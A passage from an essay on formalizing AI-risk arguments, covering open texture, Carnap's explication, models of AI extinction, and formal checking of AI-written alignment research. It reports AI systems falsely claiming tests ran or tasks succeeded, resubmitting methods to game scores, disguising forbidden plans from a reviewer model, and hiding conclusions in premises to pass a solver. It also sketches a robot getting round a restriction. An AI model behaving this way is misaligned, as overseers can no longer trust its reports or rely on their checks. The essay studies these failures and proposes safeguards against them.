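When the test does find a fault, it can't determine which number is to blame. Suppose that a single expert, rather than a group, had stated the four figures in the tree about money and voting. She could make them fit by changing any one of them:

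| Figure to change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction overall | 17% | 20.7% |
| Probability of the event | 37% | 15.6% |
| Extinction if the event happens | 31.6% | 21.6% |
| Extinction if it doesn't | 14.3% | 8.4% |

The first repair makes her more worried about AI. The second makes the event unlikely, and the third makes it a much weaker warning sign. With the fourth, it would be very good news if 2030 passes without the event. A program could also spread the correction over all four numbers, as the one for GPT-4o-mini did, but only on mathematical grounds. The expert has to use her views about AI to decide which of her numbers she trusts least.

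### False precision

One objection to attaching probabilities to a map is that nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented event to the nearest percentage point, and that exact figures make speculation look like measurement. Carlsmith concedes much of this. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and optimistic and pessimistic estimates for the individual premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He offers numbers anyway because he thinks they communicate his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk".

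In *Discussion*, Meyer gives several replies to the objection. People who say "highly likely" are already reasoning with rough probabilities, and writing the numbers down lets others examine them. The 5% result is also conditional on Carlsmith's assumptions, not a measurement of the world. A decision often depends only on whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or to 0.9. A model can also use ranges instead of single figures.

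The first reply is right that vague words can hide a large disagreement. The reply about conditions is also correct, but people tend to quote the 5% and leave out the assumptions. Ranges are the most direct answer, and they show how imprecise the estimates are. If each of Carlsmith's six credences could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, the overall probability could be anywhere from 1.6% to 12.7%.

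Ranges also make incoherence harder to detect, because a program can report a fault only if no set of numbers within the ranges is consistent. A margin of two percentage points on each of the four figures in the experts' tree is enough to remove the conflict between 17% and 20.7%.

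## What formalization leaves out

A credence requires a definite claim. Someone who gives 40% to "AI will disempower humanity" may have coherent credences without having decided which futures would make the sentence true. A writer can leave that undecided in prose, but anyone who judges whether a formula is true has to decide it. This problem differs from mistranslation because the author may never have had an exact meaning in mind.

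### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the problem in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nobody can say whether it would still be a cat, because nobody has ever needed a rule for such animals. Waismann called this open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the predicate applies.

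Open texture is easy to confuse with ambiguity and vagueness. The examples of vagueness and open texture below come from Shapiro and Roberts, who take the open texture example from a dictionary by Simon Blackburn.

| Property | Example | What would settle a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Light" can mean not heavy or not dark | Learning which one the speaker meant |
| Vagueness | No exact height separates tall men from the rest | Agreeing on a cut-off, such as 1.835 m |
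| Open texture | "Mother", if one woman supplies the egg, another carries the child and a third raises it | A new decision about how to use the word |

Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, since nobody can write rules for cases they haven't thought of. Philosophers dispute how he distinguished the two. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, for example, rejects his view that open texture is the possibility of vagueness.

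Shapiro and Roberts also observe that open texture can become evident when something people took for granted stops being true. For example, people could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Many words in the AI risk debate were first used to describe people, and some of what we take for granted about people may not be true of AI systems.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In a 1958 passage reproduced in *legal theory*, he says that a word like "vehicle" must have a "core of settled meaning", which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as roller skates.

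Hart's later chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* adds that the lawmakers' aim may be as unsettled as their words. They chose quiet over drivers' convenience when they banned cars from the park, but if they never thought of electric toy cars, they haven't chosen between quiet and children's pleasure. They could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but Hart says this would settle the question "in advance, but also in the dark". Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) recounts that Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further, insisting that a rule's wording alone could never determine a legal outcome.

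Zeifert (2020) points out in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann's examples are mostly bizarre while Hart's are ordinary, and regards this as a difference of degree. The hard cases for AI are closer to Hart's examples.

Some words are easier to apply than others. Hart thinks a rule against killing works well because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, whereas "a fair rate" is clear only at the extremes. "Extinction" is more like killing, and "disempowerment" is more like a fair rate. An argument that concludes with extinction therefore has a clearer conclusion, though its premises may still contain vague words such as "power-seeking".

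### Three concepts and their hard cases

Suppose an AI system analysing climate data runs out of computing time and asks its operators for more. This could count as seeking power, because computing time would help with almost any goal. But the system asked openly, the operators can refuse, and the request is only for the task they gave it. When people gather resources, they usually keep an interest in them after the job is done, so we rarely have to decide whether that interest is part of what "seeking power" means.

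The answer affects this simple argument:

1. Systems trained on long tasks seek power.
2. Systems that seek power are dangerous.
3. So systems trained on long tasks are dangerous.

If the request for computing time counts as power-seeking, it is evidence for premise 1, but premise 2 is then false, because a system that only asks for computing time isn't dangerous. If the request doesn't count, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 1 needs other evidence. The argument is valid either way. A reader who thinks of requests when judging premise 1 and of coups when judging premise 2 will accept both. The two senses of "intelligence" in Müller and Cannon's reconstruction have a similar effect.

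We could define power-seeking as gaining resources without permission, so that the request doesn't count. But this definition would also exclude a system that has permission to buy computing time and buys a hundred times what its task requires. Many people would find that more worrying than the request.

Deception has a similar problem. Suppose a coding model reports that it ran all the tests on a program when it ran only half. In training, people gave high ratings to reports that sounded complete and seldom checked them, so training rewarded false reports like this one. A person who gains by saying something false usually knows that it is false and wants to be believed, but there is no evidence that the model is trying to mislead anyone.

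One argument in the earlier worked example was that a deceptive system would pass the developers' tests. If the coding model counts as deceptive, that claim is false in general, because anyone who checks the logs will catch this model. If only intentional deception counts, the claim is more plausible, but false reports like this model's no longer show that AI systems deceive people. A company using the narrower definition could also truthfully announce that it had found no deception while its customers kept receiving false reports.

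Perhaps research could settle which cases count as deception. Many philosophers think words for natural kinds, such as "gold", lack open texture because science will determine what they cover. If researchers found one mechanism behind all the clear cases of deception in AI systems, they could use it to classify the unclear ones. But there may be several mechanisms, and a user who received a false report may not care which one produced it.

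Suppose people vote to let AI systems run economic policy because the systems do it better. Over several decades, they gladly hand over the courts and the army as well, until nobody can take back control. If this counts as disempowerment, the claim that AI will disempower humanity becomes more probable, because it no longer requires a hostile system. But the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe becomes less certain, and Carlsmith's 95% for it would look too high to someone who thinks people may reasonably give up such decisions. If the handover doesn't count, the 95% is easier to defend, but the first claim becomes less probable.

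Carlsmith avoids part of this difficulty because his fifth premise covers only disempowerment that results from AI systems seeking power in unintended ways. A translator who writes only Disempowered(*humanity*) loses that restriction. Even if the translation keeps it, someone would have to decide whether a system that campaigned for the votes was seeking power.

A solver can check whether the argument is valid even if nobody has decided whether SeeksPower(*a*) is true for the system that asked for computing time. But the formula has to be either true or false, so anyone assessing whether the premises are true has to choose one. Assigning a probability of 50% doesn't avoid the choice, because that would normally express uncertainty about what the system is doing, and here we could know everything about the request and still not know whether it counts as seeking power.

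### Carnap's defence of exact concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that replacing loose concepts with exact ones, which he called explication, was often progress. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes his requirements that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, "fruitful" means useful in scientific or philosophical theories, for instance in stating laws, and simplicity matters only once the other requirements are met.

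The new concept need not cover the same things as the old one. People once called whales fish, and biologists did better with a concept of fish that excluded them. Scientists likewise replaced "warm" first with "warmer than" and then with temperature in degrees. On this view, a definition of power-seeking is not flawed just because it settles cases that ordinary usage left open, or even reverses a few that seemed clear. Researchers can also keep several exact versions of one concept for different purposes.

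P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving a typical philosophical problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Sundell (2020) states the general objection in *Changing the Subject*: an answer about the Gs doesn't answer a question about the Fs. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that slogans like "changes the subject" don't do justice to Strawson's critique, and that existing replies don't defeat the full version.

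Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing is lost if stating a problem exactly makes it disappear. That may be true of some old puzzles about truth or meaning. The reply is weaker for AI, because people who ask whether AI will take control away from them are asking about their future, and greater precision won't make that question disappear.

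Suppose a researcher defines an AI system's power as the share of the world's computing capacity it controls. The definition is exact and simple, and it is fruitful because researchers can measure the share every year and look for trends. Now suppose the researcher shows that no AI system will control more than 1% of that capacity by 2040. A system that advises most heads of government could still have enormous influence with far less. To conclude that no system will have much power in the ordinary sense, the researcher needs the further premise that a system without much computing capacity can't have much power. That premise uses "power" in the ordinary sense, so somebody has to judge it without the exact definition.

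Dutilh Novaes and Reck find a tension between similarity and fruitfulness, which they connect to a "paradox of adequate formalization". If the new concept is very close to the old one, we may learn little from it, but if it differs enough to teach us something new, we have less reason to think that what we learn is about the old concept. For AI risk, it seems sensible to accept a new definition for some purposes and not others. Share of computing capacity could be a good concept for a regulator deciding which companies to inspect, even though it is a poor one for deciding whether humanity is safe.

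### Hedges, analogies, loops and questions

Formalization can also lose information unrelated to the meaning of predicates, such as hedges. A number can represent a hedge like "probably", but not one about how much thought went into a claim. Carlsmith gave his sixth premise 95% without much thought, but another writer might give it 95% after a year of study. Both would enter the same number in a network, but a good objection should probably move Carlsmith's number further.

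Analogies lose something when a translator has to list how two things are alike. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The son has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or how slowly he did it. LeCun's comparison of AI to turbojets leaves similar questions open. A translator might write that engineers made turbojets safe by gradual refinement, and that AI resembles turbojets in whatever made this possible. But a reader of the original comparison has reason to ask what made it possible and whether AI developers can do the same. She might notice, for example, that engineers can run a jet engine on the ground before anyone flies with it. The formal version gives her no reason to look for such features.

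Feedback loops are a problem for Bayesian networks, which can't contain cycles. Suppose company A cuts four weeks from its safety testing, and each company responds to every cut by the other with a cut half as long. Company B cuts two weeks, A cuts another week, B cuts half a week, and so on. The total is

4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8 weeks.

A network with a single arrow from A to B includes only the first two cuts, which total six weeks. If each company matched the other's cuts in full, they would keep cutting until no testing was left, but the network would show only eight weeks of cuts. A modeller can avoid the cycle by making a separate node for each company in each round, but must then decide how many rounds to include, and the larger graph makes it harder to see that a simple loop produces the result.

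A list of premises can also omit the question the text was meant to answer. "Nobody can guarantee that this system is safe" is a strong reply to "Should we let it run a nuclear power station without supervision?" but a weak reply to "Will it cause a disaster this year?", even though its formula is the same in both cases. In PEEL's comparison, Yampolskiy's conclusion is about guaranteeing control, while LeCun's is about managing risks. Recording both as answers to "Is AI dangerous?" makes the two men seem to disagree more directly than they do. Including the question in the map as its own node easily prevents this.

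### What a model of extinction would need

The losses so far come from translating a text. Another approach is to build a formal model of the situation the text describes and see whether the predicted events occur in it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model must contain to be informative. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They name it after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether AI systems will ever be able to pursue a goal to that extreme.

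They explain their method with a story in which Alice aims a rocket at the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because the Moon will move before the rocket arrives. A model can help evaluate Bob's argument even if its figures for speed and distance are somewhat inaccurate. But a model in which the Moon stands still is useless for this purpose, however accurate it is in other ways.

Kovarik and colleagues then go through a typical argument for the hypothesis and derive a condition from each step:

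| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms | These concepts must not be basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything | An online conference space made of inert objects |
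| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can only crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them | At least one such way exists | An imagined model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

For the last step, they imagine a power-seeking robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot out of its own parts, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its owners hadn't foreseen. In a model where "the robot stays inside the circle" is one of the rules, the robot can do none of these things. The model would show that the restriction works, but only because the modeller had assumed that it does.

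The condition about "help" and "harm" also applies to many of the formulas in earlier sections, because predicates such as Risk(x) are labels of the same kind. They can be used to check whether a conclusion follows, but not to find out whether an AI system with a given goal would do harm, because the person who applies the label has already decided that.

Another general condition is that the modeller must at least have tried to represent the real situation accurately. Chess, for example, is not a good model of a medieval war.

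Finally, a rigorous theoretical argument requires that an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. This is possible for simple problems and some variants of poker. The real world meets all the other conditions but not this one. Each of the others tends to make a model harder to analyse, because it gives the agent more actions whose consequences the experts have to consider. If the agent can dismantle anything, copy itself and bargain with people, proving that one strategy is nearly the best may be hopeless. Experiments are the obvious alternative, but they may require building the powerful systems whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

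The claim that every model meeting these conditions is too complex is a conjecture. The paper shows by example that the conditions are independent of one another, but it doesn't prove the claim. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that a model is informative. A model of the rocket that includes the Moon's motion would still be uninformative if it left out the Moon's diameter.

Formal models let researchers make progress by dividing the problem into parts they can study separately. A small model in which an agent escapes a restriction by copying itself would refute the claim that such restrictions always work, even if the model contained no people. But it wouldn't show what happens when the same agent can also bargain with its overseers.

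### When failing to formalize is useful

Defenders of formalization can reply that a failed attempt often reveals an ambiguity that readers had missed. Carnap's work on what it means for evidence to "confirm" a hypothesis is a good example. In 1945 Carl Hempel observed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other.

1. Evidence confirms any claim that implies it. So the cheating confirms "the system cheated and it will rain in Paris tomorrow".
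2. Whatever confirms a claim also confirms what follows from it. So the cheating confirms that it will rain in Paris tomorrow.

Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirms". Evidence E may raise the probability of a hypothesis H, so that P(H | E) > P(H), or it may make H likely, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold. Suppose the cheating initially had a probability of 20%, rain has a probability of 30%, and the two are independent. Learning about the cheating raises the probability of the combined claim from 6% to 30%, so step 1 is correct if "confirms" means "raises the probability of". But the probability of rain stays at 30%, so step 2 is wrong in that sense. Step 2 is correct if "confirms" means "makes likely", because rain is at least as probable as cheating and rain together. The argument seems to work only because it switches meanings between the two steps.

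The distinction is also useful in the AI risk debate. Someone who says the cheating confirms that AI will cause a catastrophe may mean that it raises the probability from 5% to 6%, while a listener takes them to mean that a catastrophe is now likely.

Some attempts to formalize an argument fail because the formal language is too limited, not because the argument is ambiguous. For example, a network may be unable to represent a race between companies. Others fail because a term has open texture, and nobody has decided whether it covers a particular case. An author who wrote about disempowerment may never have considered whether willingly handing over power counts. If she says it doesn't when asked, she is probably deciding the matter then, not remembering what she meant. Her answer makes the argument more precise, but readers who accepted the old version still have to decide whether they accept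 the new one.

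## Formal checking of arguments written by AI

Carlsmith spent months on his six-premise argument, and readers have had years to dispute it. An AI system can write a similar argument in minutes, and a company can run thousands of copies of the system at once. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes handing alignment research over to AI agents as a leading proposal for making superintelligence safe, which would require someone to judge what the agents write.

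In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether it improves a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can judge a claim only by thinking and arguing about it, without getting to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the far future. In alignment, he includes overall safety strategies and attempts to define agency. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't belong in this category, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

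Carlsmith found the AI systems of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He worries more about how people would judge the systems' work. Philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good but persistently disagree about the big questions. If developers train an AI system on such judges' approval, it may learn to appeal to their biases.

Bowkis and colleagues think this could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. It is hard to decide what a test result shows about behaviour outside the test, and to combine many results that may share a mistake. Physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. A company that relies on a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous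 system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Research with an outside check

Agents can do well on tasks where a measurement determines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program without seeing the test questions.

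The best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one for deception, and 26% for sycophancy, where the model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The top-scoring methods for all ten behaviours also beat the untrained models on tests that the agents didn't know about. But when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

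In mathematics, a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs, is a stronger check than a test score. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. One 199-page manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library. A mathematician can therefore check that those nine lines match the original problem and let Lean check the proof.

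Someone still has to compare the formal statements with the original problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote a few days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements as a whole matched. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Without a formal proof, people have to read the whole manuscript. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for an earlier set of research problems, correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

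Some alignment research is close enough to mathematics to benefit from formal checking. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of a theorem about debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The theorem gives success probabilities of 3/5, and Irving explains that what matters is that they exceed 1/2. Lean can check the theorem, but it can't check whether real AI systems and human judges meet the theorem's assumptions, which is a conceptual question.

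Unlike the zeta manuscript, a typical conceptual argument has more premises than steps of reasoning, perhaps eight premises and two or three steps. A program that checks the steps saves the reader little work, because most of the doubt is about the premises.

### The case for checking conceptual arguments

Defenders of formal checking could still make the following case for using it on AI-written conceptual research:

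1. A program can faithfully translate the arguments into logic.
2. Invalid arguments are a common failure in such research.
3. The check costs less than having an expert read the argument.
4. Arguments that pass are usually better than arguments that fail.
5. So formal checking would help people judge the research.

Premise 1 is most plausible when an argument is already laid out as a clear list. Ryu and colleagues had people check Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations of reconstructed arguments into first-order logic, and 99.0% were correct. Translations from ordinary prose are much less reliable, but developers could require an AI author to number its premises and define its terms, which few human authors would tolerate. The definitions would still contain words with open texture, such as "power" or "control".

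Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written conceptual arguments are invalid, so premise 2 is mostly a guess. Peer reviews of AI papers provide some indirect evidence. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu and colleagues found that 15.2% of the criticisms in a sample were wrong or rested on a false premise. Their engine easily turned such criticisms into valid arguments. They didn't look for invalid reasoning, so the study can't show which fault is more common, but it shows that false premises are common enough to need their own check.

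Formal checking would catch only some of the faults that Bowkis and colleagues list in current AI research. Models write convincing but false proofs, which a proof assistant would reject. They also oversell unfinished work and cheat on tests. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An argument with "the experiment succeeded" as a premise can be valid, and so pass a formal check, even if the experiment never finished.

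Premise 3 is true of the solver, which runs without paid labor, but people still have to check the translation and judge the premises. The 15 graduate students who annotated *ReviewScore* spent 244 hours on 657 criticisms and questions, or about 22 minutes per item, although most were only a few sentences long and a program had already split them into premises. The time presumably includes reading the papers under review. Formal checking saves expert time only if it rejects many bad arguments before an expert sees them, which depends on premise 2.

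Whether premise 4 is true depends on how the author responds to the check. If authors don't know about the check, an invalid argument probably indicates careless thinking. But if an engine rewrites every argument until it passes, as Ryu and colleagues' engines do, good and bad arguments all pass, so passing doesn't help tell them apart.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone, because it also depends on people using the verdict sensibly. A reader who sees the word "valid" beside an argument may examine its premises less carefully.

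### How translation errors add up

A translator that is right about almost every premise can still be wrong about many arguments. Suppose an argument has eight premises, the average in Ryu and colleagues' dataset, and that errors in different premises are independent. With 99% accuracy per premise, the chance that all eight are correct is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

With 95% accuracy, it is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

If each premise has a 99% chance of being translated correctly, and errors are independent, a report with forty premises has a 67% chance of containing no mistranslations. At 95% accuracy per premise, that chance falls to 13%.

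Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. A translator that mistranslates "deceptive" in one premise may do so in every premise that contains the word. This concentrates errors in fewer arguments, so more arguments are fully correct. With eight premises per argument and 95% accuracy per premise, the share of fully correct arguments could range from 60%, if no argument contains more than one error, to 95%, if every argument with an error has all eight premises wrong. But concentrated errors may be harder to notice, because the formulas will share the same wrong meaning.

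A wrong formula doesn't always change the verdict. If it makes a valid argument look invalid, somebody will probably find the error because the author has a reason to complain, but the author has no such reason if it makes an invalid argument look valid.

### An aid, a filter or a reward

The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on what people use the check for.

| Use | If the check wrongly passes an argument | If the check wrongly rejects an argument |
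|---|---|---|
| Aid to a human reader | The reader may overlook a gap | The reader wastes a few minutes |
| Filter on submissions | A bad argument reaches a reader | A good argument reaches nobody |
| Reward in training | The model learns to write more arguments like it | The model learns to avoid good arguments of that kind |

Used as an aid, the check gives the reader a list of premises and perhaps a countermodel. She can compare the countermodel with the original text and reject it if it rests on a bad translation. Splitting the argument into premises may help her even if the solver finds nothing. The *ReviewScore* annotators often disagreed about whole criticisms because a single criticism could contain both true and false premises, which each annotator weighed differently.

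A filter is riskier because nobody sees what it removes. Suppose 1,000 arguments arrive, and the filter rejects 90% of the invalid ones but also 8% of the valid ones because of translation errors. If 200 arguments are invalid, it rejects 180 invalid arguments and 64 valid ones, so about a quarter of its rejections are mistakes. If only 20 are invalid, it rejects 18 invalid arguments and about 78 valid ones, so about four fifths of its rejections are mistakes. These hypothetical figures show why the case for a filter depends on premise 2. The filter would also reject most defeasible arguments, which aren't supposed to be valid, unless someone first added a connecting premise to each.

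Authors can also get an invalid argument past a filter by resubmitting it. Suppose a translator accidentally repairs a certain invalid argument in 5% of its attempts. An agent that submits the same text 20 times then has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. Agents already do this with noisy tests. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. A filter should therefore keep its first verdict on a text unless a person finds an error in the translation.

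Using the check as a reward is the riskiest option, because training changes the arguments the model writes. A developer would have a model write many arguments, then train it to write more like the ones that passed. This rewards careful reasoning, but also anything else that gets an argument past the solver.

### A conclusion hidden in a premise

Suppose a model has to argue that a monitor, a program that watches another AI system for sabotage, is good enough to rely on. Its first attempt is:

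> The monitor caught every sabotage attempt in our tests. So it will catch every attempt in use.

The solver rejects this, since a monitor could succeed in the tests and fail in use. The crudest way round the solver is to add the connecting premise "if it caught every attempt in our tests, it will catch every attempt in use". A program could be written to detect such additions, but the model might then produce this version:

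> A monitor is robust if it works as well in use as it does in tests. Our monitor passed the standard robustness tests and is therefore robust. It caught every sabotage attempt in our tests. So it will catch every attempt in use.

A hasty translator would write:

```
∀x ((Robust(x) ∧ CatchesAllInTests(x)) → CatchesAllInUse(x))
Robust(monitor)
CatchesAllInTests(monitor)
Therefore: CatchesAllInUse(monitor)
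```

The argument is valid. The first premise follows from the definition of "robust", and the third states what happened in the tests. All the doubt about the original argument is now in the second premise, that the monitor is robust. Given the definition and the third premise, this amounts to saying that the monitor will catch every attempt in use, although it looks like another test result. A check for circular arguments wouldn't detect this, because no single premise states the conclusion.

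This can happen without any intent on the model's part, as long as the model produces both versions at some point in training and receives a reward for the second. If the reward also depends on human approval, the most successful versions will be those whose weakest premise attracts the least attention. Bowkis and colleagues expect this from optimisation for approval in general, since the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

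Some evidence suggests that models do such things under milder pressure. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as an axiom when it couldn't finish a proof. In eight of the cases that Chen and colleagues flagged, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. None of the eight attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on reward could behave worse. A disguised method in their experiment would also have had to pass hidden tests, but no such tests exist for a conceptual argument, so the reviewer is the only check on it.

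### A procedure that is harder to game

A defensible procedure would keep the tasks separate, so that no system can both write an argument and decide what it means.

1. **The AI author submits a final text.** It numbers its premises, defines its terms and can't revise the wording after seeing the verdict. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule, under which agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they learned its score.
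2. **A separate translator writes the formulas.** It should be a model from another developer, and it shouldn't know whether anyone hopes the argument will pass. Ideally it would receive the sentences in random order, without a label on the conclusion. It may still guess which sentence is the conclusion, but it has no instruction to make the argument work.
3. **A third model translates the formulas back into English.** It sees neutral predicate names and their definitions, but not the original text. A person compares the result with what the author wrote.
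4. **The developer publishes the list of premises.** Each entry states whether the premise is a definition, a claim from the text or an addition, and which other work it depends on.
5. **People and models search for objections.** They look for defeaters of each premise and each step, and the developer publishes what they find.
6. **People judge the premises.** They record their judgements before they see the solver's verdict, so that the word "valid" can't influence them.

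In the monitor example, the second step would probably make the difference. A translator with no stake in the result should notice that "passed the standard robustness tests" and "robust" are separate claims:

```
∀x ((Robust(x) ∧ CatchesAllInTests(x)) → CatchesAllInUse(x))
PassedRobustnessTests(monitor)
CatchesAllInTests(monitor)
Therefore: CatchesAllInUse(monitor)
```

The solver now returns a monitor that passed every test but isn't robust. To repair the argument, someone has to add the premise that passing the robustness tests makes a monitor robust, which then goes on the public list. An engineer who reads it can ask how closely those tests resemble real use, which the author should have addressed. If the translator misses the distinction, the comparison in the third step won't help, because the English version will also contain the claim that the monitor is robust. The people who judge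 the premises would then have to notice that nobody has shown the monitor to be robust.

The fourth step includes dependencies because errors spread. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Leech and colleagues point out that another manuscript depends on two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If an AI system writes fifty arguments about safety that all assume monitoring is reliable, and someone refutes that assumption, readers should be able to find all fifty.

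Using a different model in each role helps only to a point, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Language models also can't yet take over the last step. *ReviewScore* (Ryu et al., 2025) tested eight models, which agreed only moderately with people about which criticisms and questions were misinformed, with kappas of 0.3 to 0.4. Newer models may do better, but they would need to be tested. Even the task itself differs, since a paper's text often settles whether a criticism of it is accurate, and nothing comparable settles whether a superintelligence would keep a destructive goal.

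The procedure also costs more than asking an expert to read the argument. That may be worthwhile for the few arguments a company relies on when deciding to release a system, but not for everything its agents write.

### Evidence that would show it helps

Carlsmith's essay proposes the most direct test, in which researchers put deliberate mistakes into conceptual research, find people who can't detect them unaided, and see whether some form of AI assistance helps. Researchers could apply this to formal checking by giving three groups of reviewers the same arguments and the same amount of time. The first group would get only the prose, the second would also get a list of premises, and the third would get both, along with the formulas and the solver's result.

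The mistakes should include invalid steps, words that change meaning, hidden conclusions and false premises. Some arguments should contain no mistakes, to measure how often each group raises false alarms. The third group ought to do best on invalid steps. If it does worse than the others on false premises, the solver's verdict is probably making reviewers careless. If the second group does as well as the third overall, the benefit comes from writing the premises down, and developers could leave out the solver.

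Deliberate mistakes are usually the kind that people make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make different ones. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The researchers should therefore also use AI-written arguments in which experts have found real mistakes.

A second test would show whether arguments that pass the check are more likely to have true conclusions. Carlsmith points out that questions in futurism have known answers when the events have already happened, provided that the model hasn't learned about them. Researchers could take questions that were settled after a model's training data ended and have the model argue for both answers. If its arguments for the wrong answers pass the solver as often as its arguments for the right ones, validity doesn't help to identify the right answer.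 A capable model would probably produce this result, since it can choose whatever premises it needs. People might still judge the premises in a way that favours the right answers, and the same experiment could measure that.

Before anyone adopts the check as a reward, they should test it by training one copy of a model with it and another without it. Experts who don't know which copy wrote which argument would then look for hidden conclusions and decide which arguments they accept. Nobody should train on the experts' judgements, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues kept some of their tests hidden from the agents. If training with the reward makes more arguments pass the solver but the experts don't accept more of them, the model has learned to satisfy the solver without arguing better.
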